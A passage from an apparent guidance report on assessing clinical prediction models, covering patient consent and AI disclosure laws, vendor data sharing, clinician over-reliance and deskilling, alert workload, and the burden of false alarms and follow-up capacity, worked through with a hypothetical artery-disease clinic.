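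For low-risk models the two approaches differ little, since Stein and colleagues accept a website notice as disclosure. For the deterioration alert they could differ greatly, depending on how the hospital rates its risk. The notice would be enough if the hospital rated the alert as low-risk, but an intermediate rating would require a consent discussion with every patient on the ward, because refusing the alert could be dangerous. Stein and colleagues leave the rating to each hospital, which has an interest in choosing the lower one.

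### Whether to require consent for every model

Supporters of consent argue that patients are entitled to decide what happens to their bodies and their information, and that a score can influence both. They also argue that patients who later discover a hidden model will trust the hospital less. Some patients have a more specific reason to object. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* that refusal can be rational for people whom the developers barely included in their data. They write about language models, but the point applies here too. The artery clinic's 120 patients who need an interpreter are in this position, because nobody knows how well the model works for them.

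The simplest argument against requiring consent everywhere is that many patients never answer. If 40% of the clinic's patients returned a permission form, and they were as likely to be ill as the rest, the model would find 184 people with the disease instead of 460. People who struggle with English or rarely open letters would probably be left out more often than others, which could widen the gaps that the fairness review is meant to find. If the clinic instead announced the model and let patients opt out, and 3% did so, the model would still find about 446 people with the disease.

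Opting out is not always practical. The artery clinic can exclude a patient by putting a code in her record, but a hospital may be unable to remove one patient from an alert built into its monitoring system. Temsah and colleagues think a patient's objection to unwanted technology can deserve substantial weight, especially when privacy is at stake. They think a demand that the hospital provide a separate service without the technology is harder to justify, because it uses staff and money that other patients need.

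Signing a consent form gives patients little protection if they can't refuse. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* calls the forms that patients must accept to get any care "front-door consent", and says that patients rarely read or understand them. It summarizes Kayte Spector-Bagdady and Alex John London's argument that consent cannot replace standards for safety, effectiveness and equity. A consent form therefore does not remedy the artery model's lower sensitivity in group B.

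Mello, Char and Xu also caution that telling patients about every tool could overwhelm them and erode their trust. This is a good argument against a separate notice for each model, but not against a single general one. One patient whom Stein and colleagues interviewed suggested something similar: "one disclosure is fine per setting."

It is harder to explain why doctors should mention a risk score if they need not mention older decision tools, such as an electrocardiogram reader. Stein and colleagues reply that AI tools are harder to explain, have less consistent proof of benefit, usually prompt an action, and almost always appear without the clinician having asked for them. They add that patients have clearly said they want to know. These differences apply to some models, but a clinical prediction model may be a short formula that is easier to explain than the electrocardiogram reader. The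 reply therefore supports telling patients about any tool that starts a new course of care, whether or not anyone calls it AI. By that standard, the artery clinic should mention its model even if it only adds up points for age, smoking and blood pressure.

Clinicians and patients are likely to weigh these arguments differently. In focus groups with 19 people at the Texas Medical Center, clinicians and patient advocates disagreed about notifying patients, though only two of the participants were patient advocates (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*).

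For most screening models, the best approach seems to be a public notice, a way to opt out where that is easy to provide and safe, and an explanation when the score leads to an offer of care. Asking permission in advance makes more sense when the prediction itself could hurt or stigmatize the patient, or when the hospital wants to use the data for something other than care.

### Which laws require disclosure

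*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) notes that Congress has passed no significant legislation on AI in health care. US disclosure rules therefore come mainly from the states, and many cover only chatbots, AI-generated messages or recordings of visits.

| Jurisdiction | Requirement | Does it reach prediction models? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, since September 2025 | Practitioners must disclose AI they use for diagnostic purposes | Yes, if they help with diagnosis or treatment choices |
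| Texas, since January 2026 | Providers must give notice when they use AI in care | Probably, but the wording is unclear |
| California, since January 2025 | Notice on AI-generated messages about clinical information | No |
| Louisiana and Rhode Island, since mid-2026 | Notice when AI records or documents a visit | No |
| Arizona, from January 2027 | Informed consent before behavioral health services that involve AI | Apparently |
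| Italy | Patients must be told whenever AI is used in their care | Yes |
| European Union, since August 2026 | Notice when a person interacts directly with AI | Not if the model runs in the background |

Texas has the broadest of the state disclosure rules. Its 2025 law, *S.B. No. 1188*, covers AI recommendations on a diagnosis or course of treatment that are based on a patient's medical record, a description that closely fits the artery model. However, the law does not define AI, so it is unclear whether a simple scoring formula counts.

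The newer Texas law, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), includes systems that generate predictions in its definition of an AI system. Providers must give the notice by the day they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency, and may use a link to a web page. But the notice must state that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system, which suits a chatbot better than a score the patient never sees. The law firm Reed Smith calls the language "clunky" and expects the authorities to require notice of an interaction. Another law firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, says in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* that the law could affect virtually any AI system used in care.

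A Texas hospital would be wise to follow the broader reading, since a web page costs little. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the provider first has 60 days to correct the violation. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not.

California's law is much narrower. It applies to generative AI, and *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) notes that it exempts messages a licensed provider has read and reviewed. If the artery clinic sent flagged patients letters that a language model wrote and no licensed provider reviewed, the letters would need a notice but the score would not. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to notify patients specifically that they use AI.

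Colorado had planned broader duties but narrowed its law in May 2026. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) explains that organizations covered by HIPAA are now largely exempt, except when they use automated systems for employment decisions or to decide who qualifies for financial assistance. Colorado, Maine and Rhode Island also require consent for some uses of AI in therapy, mainly recording or transcribing sessions.

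Arizona's rule could affect prediction models more, because it explicitly covers machine learning and is not limited to recordings. Silverboard and colleagues report that behavioral health professionals will have to obtain and document consent before providing services that involve machine learning. A therapist who used a machine-learning score for suicide risk would seem to need the client's consent first.

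*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* contrasts Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which covers any use of AI in a patient's care, with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers direct interaction with an AI system. If the artery clinic were in Italy, it would have to tell its patients about the model, but Article 50 alone would not require this elsewhere in the European Union.

### Sharing patient data with vendors

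Patients may accept a risk score but still object to a company keeping their records. Temsah and colleagues advise clinicians to tell patients whether identifiable information leaves the institution, and they consider its transfer to an outside vendor one of the better reasons to refuse a tool.

If the contract required by HIPAA lets a vendor remove identifying details from patients' records, the vendor can use the resulting data for its own products. Patients would probably see that as quite different from having their own risk calculated, so reviewers should check whether the contract permits it. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* relays an insurer's advice to make sure AI tools do not use patients' health information to train other tools. Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements,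 Per State Laws*, likewise suggests that practices review how vendors use the data a tool collects.

State law can be stricter. California generally prohibits providers from sharing or using medical information for purposes not necessary for care, unless the patient or another law authorizes it. Texas requires hospitals to keep electronic health records physically in the United States, even when a cloud company stores them. It also limits access to people who need the information for work related to treatment, payment or health care operations. A vendor's engineer who wanted the records to develop an unrelated product would not seem to qualify.

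Before approving a purchased model, reviewers should know which parts of the record leave the hospital, how long the vendor keeps them and what happens to them when the contract ends. They should ask the same about the model's scores, which are new health information. Most of the patients flagged at the artery clinic do not have the disease, so a vendor that keeps their scores has records wrongly suggesting that they do.

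If the vendor calculates scores on its own servers, the clinic should also remove the records of patients who have opted out before it sends the data. If it only hides those patients' flags, the vendor still receives their records. The clinic should test that the removal works before it offers patients an opt-out.

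## Assessing effects on clinicians' skill, judgment and workload

A clinical prediction model also changes the work of the doctors and nurses who use it. They may follow it when it is wrong, lose practice at something it now does for them, or spend much of a shift answering its alerts. Fair treatment of the workforce is one of the aims of HEAL-AI assessments, and the interviews cover how people and the tool will interact. But clinicians can't reliably foresee changes in their own judgment, so reviewers also need evidence from experiments and trials.

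### Four ways judgment can weaken

Over-reliance, or wrongly following the model, affects a single decision. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. A doctor at the artery clinic would make an error of commission by ordering a test for a flagged patient whose arteries looked normal on a scan last month. The doctor would make an error of omission by dismissing a patient's leg pain because the model did not flag her. Errors of omission are harder to detect because they leave no trace until the patient receives a late diagnosis.

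Deskilling happens gradually. *Ontological deskilling* explains that once a model does a task, clinicians do it less often and lose the repetition and correction that kept them good at it. Results may look fine while the model is running, but the loss appears when the model goes down or when a patient has a form of the disease it doesn't detect.

A trainee may never learn the skill, which Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call "upskilling inhibition" and others call never-skilling. A new doctor at the artery clinic could become good at explaining scores without learning which symptoms should make her suspect the disease. Senior doctors are at some risk too. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience may still know little about a particular presentation.

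Moral deskilling means that clinicians stop weighing harms because the tool seems to have done it for them. When the clinic set its threshold, it decided how many unnecessary tests one earlier diagnosis was worth, but only for its patients as a whole. If the model flags a frail man of 88 who has said he wants no more operations, the test may do him no good even if his score is accurate. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, argue that shared decisions require doctors to understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs themselves and discuss them with the patient. If doctors stopped doing this, the notes might give "flagged by model" as the only reason for a test, and hardly anyone would decide against testing.

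Moral deskilling is the least studied of these problems. The experiments described below measure whether clinicians reached the right answer, but not whether they weighed the harms. Guidelines and targets can also weaken clinicians' moral skills, and a model can strengthen them. Stanford's mortality score, for instance, prompts conversations about patients' wishes that doctors might otherwise put off.

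### What happens when the prediction is wrong

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included test results and a chest X-ray. Without a model's predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

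These two figures give a rough idea of how much bias cancels out the benefit. If a share *q* of a model's predictions is biased, then:

average change in accuracy = 2.9 × (1 − *q*) − 11.3 × *q*

The result is zero when *q* is about 20%. In the artery clinic, group B is a fifth of the patients. If the model were biased for all of them and clinicians reacted as they did in the experiment, average accuracy would hardly change, but clinicians would be less accurate for group B than before. Reviewers should therefore check clinicians' accuracy with the model separately for each group. The estimate is crude, because half of the predictions in the experiment were biased and no real patient's care depended on the answers.

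Other experiments have found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Another experiment tested errors of omission, using cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. Ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when they worked alone, but 39% when they used the system.

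Researchers put far more errors into these experiments than a good tool makes, so the results show that clinicians are susceptible to a tool's errors, not how often patients will be harmed. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports more favorable results. Across 1,300 assessments of ear images, clinicians corrected 384 of their own errors after seeing the AI's recommendation and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When they rejected a recommendation that differed from their first diagnosis, their final answer was right only 31.7% of the time, so trusting the AI too little may have done more harm in that study than trusting it too much.

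Clinicians' own statements are a poor guide to how much they will rely on a tool. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The same article contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgment. A hospital that asks its staff whether they trust a model will not learn whether they are more likely to accept its wrong recommendations or to rely on themselves.

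Training is not a dependable remedy either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received none. Since all of them were trained, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. A specific warning may help more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students classified imaginary tissue samples, and those warned that the AI could err were less likely to adopt its bias. A clinic could tell its doctors that a model misses about one in four patients with the disease, which is more useful than advising them to be careful.

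### Whether unaided skill fades

The 22 articles in Natali and colleagues' systematic review of deskilling in medicine were interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. Direct measurements of deskilling are recent and come mainly from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

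Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers then used the software on some days and not on others, and the researchers compared only colonoscopies done without it. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

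There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. Poland suspended its bowel screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacks data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination also did not change.

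Detection with the software on was also low, at 25.3%. If the software helps as much as most trials suggest, something other than lost skill, such as a different mix of patients, probably lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that earlier trials exaggerated the software's benefit because the endoscopists in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. Their data cannot show which explanation is right.

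Two other studies found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after they used such software. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, tracked detection for three years at a center that had installed the software in half of its examination rooms. That study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

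| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies analyzed | 1,443 | 5,013 | 4,712 |
| When researchers measured unaided detection | While endoscopists used the software on other days | Before the software arrived and after its removal | Over three years, in rooms without the software |
| Change in unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |
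| Main weakness | More examinations and different patients in the second period | Some novices did few examinations after the removal | One center, no randomization |

The Norwegian novices found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% while they used it and 36.3% after it was removed. The last figure was not a statistically significant gain over the first once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists. The software therefore helped novices perform better while they used it but did not clearly improve their own skill. Experienced endoscopists showed no significant change at any stage. Natural improvement over time could also have hidden a small loss of skill in both the Norwegian study and the three-year study. In Norway, the novices' last examinations came well over a year after their first.

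Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. They measured performance after the software was gone, whereas Budzyń and colleagues measured it while endoscopists were still used to having help. The second situation, in Poland, is more relevant to a hospital because staff will have been relying on a model until it fails and will have had no time to readjust.

### From images to risk scores

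Most of these findings concern images, where the software marks a spot that the clinician can examine, whereas a risk score of 18% comes with nothing comparable to examine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, so over-reliance could be worse with risk scores. But a score often leads to a test rather than directly to treatment, and the test can correct a false positive.

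When the model fails to flag a patient who has the disease, diagnosis depends on doctors recognizing the symptoms themselves. Suppose doctors at the artery clinic would normally do this for 42 of the 140 patients the model misses. If they became half as good at it because a missing flag reassured them, 21 of those 42 would go undiagnosed. That is few compared with the 460 patients the model flags correctly, but about 12 of the 21 would come from group B, because it has 80 of the 140 missed cases.

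The evidence on deskilling is more relevant when a model replaces something clinicians were already doing. Nobody at the artery clinic ever searched 10,000 records for the disease, so there is no record-reading skill to lose. A sepsis alert is closer to colonoscopy, because nurses already judge many times a shift whether a patient is getting worse. *When technology advances faster than competence* raises the concern of deskilling from scores that estimate the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but provides no measurements. Until someone measures clinicians' unaided judgment before and after they start using a risk score, reviewers should treat deskilling from such scores as plausible but unproven.

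### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Vendors often respond to worries about over-reliance by offering to show why the model produced its output. The FDA's fourth criterion for decision-support software rests on a similar assumption, that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation need not rely on it. Experiments give this little support. Half of the clinicians in the Jabbour experiment saw explanations based on the X-ray image. The biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for those without explanations, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

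Explanations also add little when the AI is helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions plus explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more positive result, but the researchers tested only correct advice. Explanations that make doctors more likely to accept AI advice might have the same effect when the advice is wrong.

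The explanation given for a risk score is usually a list of the factors that raised it. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that many such explanations are approximations produced after the prediction, and that two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A short points-based score avoids both problems because the calculation is the explanation. A doctor can see that a patient's score includes points for smoking and ask her whether she smokes.

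Before paying for a feature that explains a model's scores, a hospital can test it with doctors on past cases, including some with wrong scores. The feature is worth having if doctors who see the explanations reject more of the wrong scores without also rejecting more of the right ones. A plain notice that the record contains no recent blood test might help more, because the doctor would then know what to check.

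### Alerts and added work

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts, including correct ones, after receiving many that were wrong or unhelpful. A model's positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. At 12%, the figure for Epic's first sepsis model, staff receive about eight alerts for each correct one. At the 13% to 26% that Wong and colleagues found for the second version, they receive about four to eight.

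Reviewers should convert these ratios into time. If a ward gets 16 sepsis alerts in a shift, two of them correct, and a nurse needs five minutes to check each one, the checks take 80 minutes. The team proposing the model should be able to say what the nurse will stop doing to make time for them. The 80 minutes doesn't include the staff time needed to follow up flagged patients.

A high rate of false alerts makes alert fatigue likely but doesn't prove it, because a nurse is right to dismiss a false alert. In a pilot, fatigue would show up as a rise over several weeks in the share of correct alerts that staff dismiss. If this happens, the hospital can raise the alert threshold, stop repeat alerts about the same patient, or send the output to one person who has time to review it.

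AI can increase or reduce clinicians' workload. In colonoscopy, *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI lengthened the inspection by only nine seconds but increased removals of hyperplastic polyps by 39%, which may mean unnecessary procedures and laboratory costs without preventing cancer. Some Norwegian endoscopists found the software's sound signal disturbing. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. That software took over part of radiologists' existing work. A model that screens records usually creates new work, so its proposers should not use the Swedish figure to promise savings.

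### When losing a skill is acceptable

Clinicians have given up many skills without regret, and some people accept losing more if care improves. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* reports the view that deskilling is inevitable when health services become more efficient, as happened with electronic records and clinical guidelines. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that fears about calculators in schools proved unfounded, but reports doubts that AI is comparable, because it increasingly takes on judgment and interpretation. Calculators are also almost never wrong, while the artery model is wrong about nearly two-thirds of the people it flags.

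The argument is strongest where a tool has improved care in a large trial. In MASAI, a randomized trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). Patients in such a program could still be better off even if their radiologists slowly lost some skill at reading scans without AI.

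For colonoscopy, Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If routine use reduced unaided detection by a fifth, roughly as in Poland, it would fall from 36.7% to about 29%. Endoscopists who had the software for at least half of their examinations would still find adenomas as often overall as before, but the patients examined without it would be worse off. In the Polish centers, detection even with the software on was lower than before the software was introduced, so it brought no visible gain there.

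It is reasonable to let a skill go when all of these conditions hold:

- Clinicians with the tool do better than unaided clinicians did before, on the hospital's own patients and in each group large enough to test.
- The tool is almost always available, or waiting for it does little harm.
- Nobody needs the skill to notice the tool's mistakes or to do other work, or else enough specialists keep it.
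- The hospital could rebuild the skill or bring it in from outside if the vendor withdrew the product.

Automated screening for diabetic eye damage comes close to meeting the conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 900 people in which one such system found 87.2% of those with the damage. Family doctors who never learned to read images of the retina lose no skill, and eye specialists keep theirs. The artery model does not meet the conditions, because it misses 140 of 600 patients, who are found mainly when their doctors recognize the disease themselves. A sepsis alert does not meet the condition on availability, because a patient can die during an outage of a few hours if nurses no longer watch for the signs.

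### What to settle before launch

The proposer team should name the unaided skill that staff must keep, in terms specific enough to test. For the artery clinic, the skill might be "suspecting the disease from leg pain or a weak pulse in a patient without a flag", whereas "clinical judgment" would be too vague.

A silent trial is a good time to measure this skill, because doctors can't yet see the scores. The clinic can count how many of the patients the model misses are diagnosed by their doctors anyway, and repeat the count a year after launch. The numbers will be small, though. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies in each phase to detect a change from 30% to 35%. Written cases are a practical supplement. If ten doctors each judged 20 cases of patients with the disease, and later repeated the exercise with new cases, the clinic would probably notice a fall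 in recognition from 70% to 57%, but not a fall to 65%.

The same session can test over-reliance if the organizers add scores to some cases and make a few of the scores wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a simulation designed to measure both diagnostic benefit and over-reliance on an AI assistant before clinics use it. Doctors should know beforehand that some scores may be wrong, and nobody should use the results to rank the doctors.

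Reviewers also need to know what happens when the model is down. Staff may not notice an outage, because a failed model and a model with nothing to report look the same on the screen. The system should therefore alert staff when it fails, and they should have a written procedure for working without it. A ward that depends on a sepsis alert needs a replacement within the hour, whereas a week's outage would only delay some calls from the artery clinic. Regular days without the model are a sensible way to practice, but may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their examinations without the software after it was introduced, and their unaided detection still fell.

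Staff must be able to disagree with the model without penalty, including subtle penalties such as extra work. If a nurse can accept a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, she will accept more flags, especially at the end of a shift. A manager who treats a high rate of agreement as good performance also encourages staff to accept flags. Asking for a brief reason in a sample of both acceptances and rejections is fairer. The hospital should review the outcomes of both, since clinicians who overrule a tool are sometimes wrong. It should also state in writing that reasonable disagreement will not count against anyone, whatever the law says about who is responsible for the decision.

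Trainees need a separate plan because correct alerts can help them the most and incorrect ones can mislead them the most, as *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes of junior physicians. The AAMC, the association of US medical schools, describes guidance that students should think first and then check AI. At the artery clinic, a trainee could write down her own estimate of a patient's risk before opening the score, then discuss any large difference with a supervisor. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes DEFT-AI, a framework for such discussions that includes asking about the trainee's diagnosis and the evidence for it.

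Trainees also need to see patients the model did not flag. About one in three flagged patients has the disease, compared with about one in 17 of all the clinic's patients. A trainee who saw only flagged patients would overestimate how common the disease is and would get no practice in being the first to suspect it.

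## Estimating the burden on patients and the capacity to follow up

A model also makes work for the patients it flags. They have to answer the phone, take time off, get to the clinic and wait for a result, and some then get a bill. Patient burden means the tests, visits, costs, worry and labels that patients face because a model is used. Reviewers can estimate much of it before launch if they know how many patients the model will flag, what happens after a flag, and how many of those patients the staff can see.

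### What can follow a flag

The first test for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs, is the ankle-brachial index, a simple comparison of blood pressure at the ankle and in the arm. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which judges the evidence for screening, says in *Peripheral Artery Disease and Cardiovascular Disease* (2018) that the test does hardly any direct harm beyond the time it takes.

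Most of the harm can come after an abnormal result. A doctor may order a scan with contrast dye to confirm it, or a stress test or angiogram to look for heart disease. Patients who start preventive drugs risk bleeding from aspirin and possibly diabetes from statins.

Correctly flagged patients can suffer these harms too. The USPSTF notes that many people with an abnormal index and no symptoms may never become ill from the disease. In two large trials, daily aspirin did not significantly reduce deaths or cardiovascular events in such people. If the flag leads to a diagnosis and a prescription for a disease that would never have made the patient ill, she has been overdiagnosed and is worse off than if she had not been flagged.

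A normal follow-up result can also be wrong. The task force found only one relevant study of the index's accuracy in a general population, with 306 Swedish participants aged 70. In that study, the index detected 15% to 20% of the people whose arteries appeared narrowed on a whole-body scan. If the artery clinic's test detected 20%, staff would tell 368 of the 460 correctly flagged patients that their arteries looked fine. Reviewers therefore need to know the sensitivity of both the model and the follow-up test.

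One test often leads to another. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, asked 376 US internists about the care that follows an unexpected test result. Of these doctors, 68.4% had seen such care cause patients psychological harm, 57.5% had seen financial harm and 15.6% physical harm. These are shares of doctors, who may each be recalling one bad case, so they are weak evidence of the risk to any one patient. The doctors' reasons for continuing are more useful to a reviewer. Over half knew of no guideline covering their most recent case, and 30.8% of those who investigated further were worried about being sued. A clinic can remove some of that pressure by writing down in advance when testing stops, for example after a normal result in a patient without symptoms.

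### How often false alarms do harm

The task force found no study that directly measured the harms of screening for peripheral arterial disease. There is much more evidence on cancer screening. *Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US* estimates what happens each year to people who turn out not to have cancer.

| Per 10,000 people screened | Lung | Breast | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|
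| False alarms | 1,470 | 750 | 290 |
| Invasive procedures that follow | 120 | 8 | 58 |
| Complications | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The artery model produces 850 false alarms per 10,000 patients, a rate between those of lung and breast screening. But the number of false alarms is a poor guide to the number of procedures. Breast screening produces more than twice as many false alarms as colorectal screening but about a seventh as many invasive procedures, probably because another image settles most doubts about a mammogram. A reviewer therefore has to ask what each step of follow-up after an alarm would be.

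Serious physical harm is rare in these programs. In a large US lung screening trial described in *The pros and cons of lung cancer screening*, 17 of every 1,000 people with a false alarm had an invasive procedure and 0.4 had a significant complication. At those rates, the artery clinic's 850 false alarms would lead to about 14 invasive procedures each time it screened its patients, and about one significant complication every three rounds. These estimates are rough because the risks of follow-up may differ between lungs and leg arteries.

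Worry is far more common. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results* reports that about 65,000 women a year in England are called back after a mammogram and turn out not to have cancer. Some remain more anxious about breast cancer for up to three years.

A false alarm can also discourage people from seeking later care. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an analysis of more than 3.5 million US screenings. Women returned for their next screening after 77% of correct all-clear results, but after 61% of false alarms that required an early repeat scan. Other data show a drop of 3%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The women who did not return had about three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screening rounds, though they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the false alarm.

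The evidence on AI tools is thinner but points the same way. *From wrist to heart* links false smartwatch alerts about an irregular heartbeat to lower perceived physical well-being. *Worthwhile or Not?* estimates that if AI checked routine brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), about 4% to 5% of patients would need extra imaging and fewer than 1% would have an aneurysm worth treating. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* describes a hospital that showed doctors the AI's reading of electrocardiograms on alternate days. A larger share of patients went on to invasive investigation on those days. Some of those patients may have had heart attacks that doctors would otherwise have missed, and others may have had an unnecessary procedure.

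### Later uses of the score

A score can stay in a patient's record long after a test has confirmed or ruled out the disease. When Stanford assessed its own model for peripheral arterial disease, Callahan and colleagues expected that other people would take an interest in the prediction once it was in the chart, and that the intended users might find new uses for it. *Physician- and Patient-Elicited Barriers and Facilitators to Implementation* (Ho, 2023) reports interviews with 14 patients and 12 physicians about the Stanford tool. One patient saw a lot of good in machine learning but expected problems if insurance companies used it for their own predictions.

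Others might use the artery clinic's score for purposes nobody reviewed it for. A life insurer that obtains the clinic's records might charge one of the 850 wrongly flagged patients more, a surgeon might hesitate to operate on another, and a second model might take the score as an input and pass the error on.

The clinic can keep the score out of the list of diagnoses, show the test result beside the score, and hide the score from the chart once a test comes back normal. But if the score is hidden, the next doctor may not understand why the patient had the test. The people who monitor the model also need the old scores, so the clinic should keep them in a separate file and log who opens it. Any new use should require a new review, even if the model hasn't changed.

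### The queue, and the people behind it

The artery clinic has 1,310 patients to call for a test. For each case it finds, it calls 1.85 people who do not have the disease (850 ÷ 460). If the clinic can do 20 tests a week and everyone comes, testing them all would take 65.5 weeks, and the average patient would wait about 33 weeks.

If the clinic lowers the threshold for group B, where the model misses a larger share of the ill patients, it finds 50 more cases and raises 180 more false alarms, or 3.6 for each extra case. The queue grows to 1,540 patients, or 77 weeks.

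The longer queue can cancel the gain for a long time. The clinic can do 1,040 tests in its first year. If it tests patients in random order, it finds about 365 cases that year with the original threshold and about 344 with the lower one. Detected cases rise by about 20 in group B (from 95 to 115) and fall by about 40 in group A (from 270 to 230). Testing the patients with the highest scores first would protect group A, but the 230 extra patients in group B have the lowest scores in the queue, so they would wait more than 65 weeks for the benefit the lower threshold was meant to give them. More test appointments would help both groups.

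These figures are for a single batch of patients. If the model keeps running and flags 25 new patients a week, the clinic's backlog will grow by five patients every week.

The 20 weekly appointments also use capacity that could serve other patients. Suppose half of them used to go to patients whose doctors had referred them for leg pain. Over 65.5 weeks, those patients would lose 655 appointments, and they may well be more likely to have the disease than the people who replace them. The model's accuracy figures don't reflect this loss. Before launch, the clinic should record how long ordinary referrals wait and decide how much longer a wait it would tolerate.

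Doctors' time in the consulting room is also limited, so a flag can displace better care even for the patient it is meant to help. USPSTF warns that time spent on the ankle test may displace preventive care that does more good. One physician whom Ho interviewed raised the same concern about patients who had not yet had a colonoscopy or a mammogram, and wondered whether to send them for the ankle test "if they have limited bandwidth".

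### Net benefit and the exchange rate

Whether 50 more cases are worth 180 more false alarms depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Net benefit is a standard measure that makes this comparison explicit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ all patients) − (false positives ÷ all patients) × (1 ÷ *k*)

Here *k*, the exchange rate, is the number of false alarms that people would accept to find one more case. With *k* = 9, the original threshold gives 0.0460 − 0.0850 ÷ 9, or 0.0366. That is as good as finding 366 cases among the 10,000 patients with no false alarms.

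| False alarms accepted per case | Original threshold | Lower threshold for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine | 0.0366 | 0.0396 |
| Three | 0.0177 | 0.0167 |

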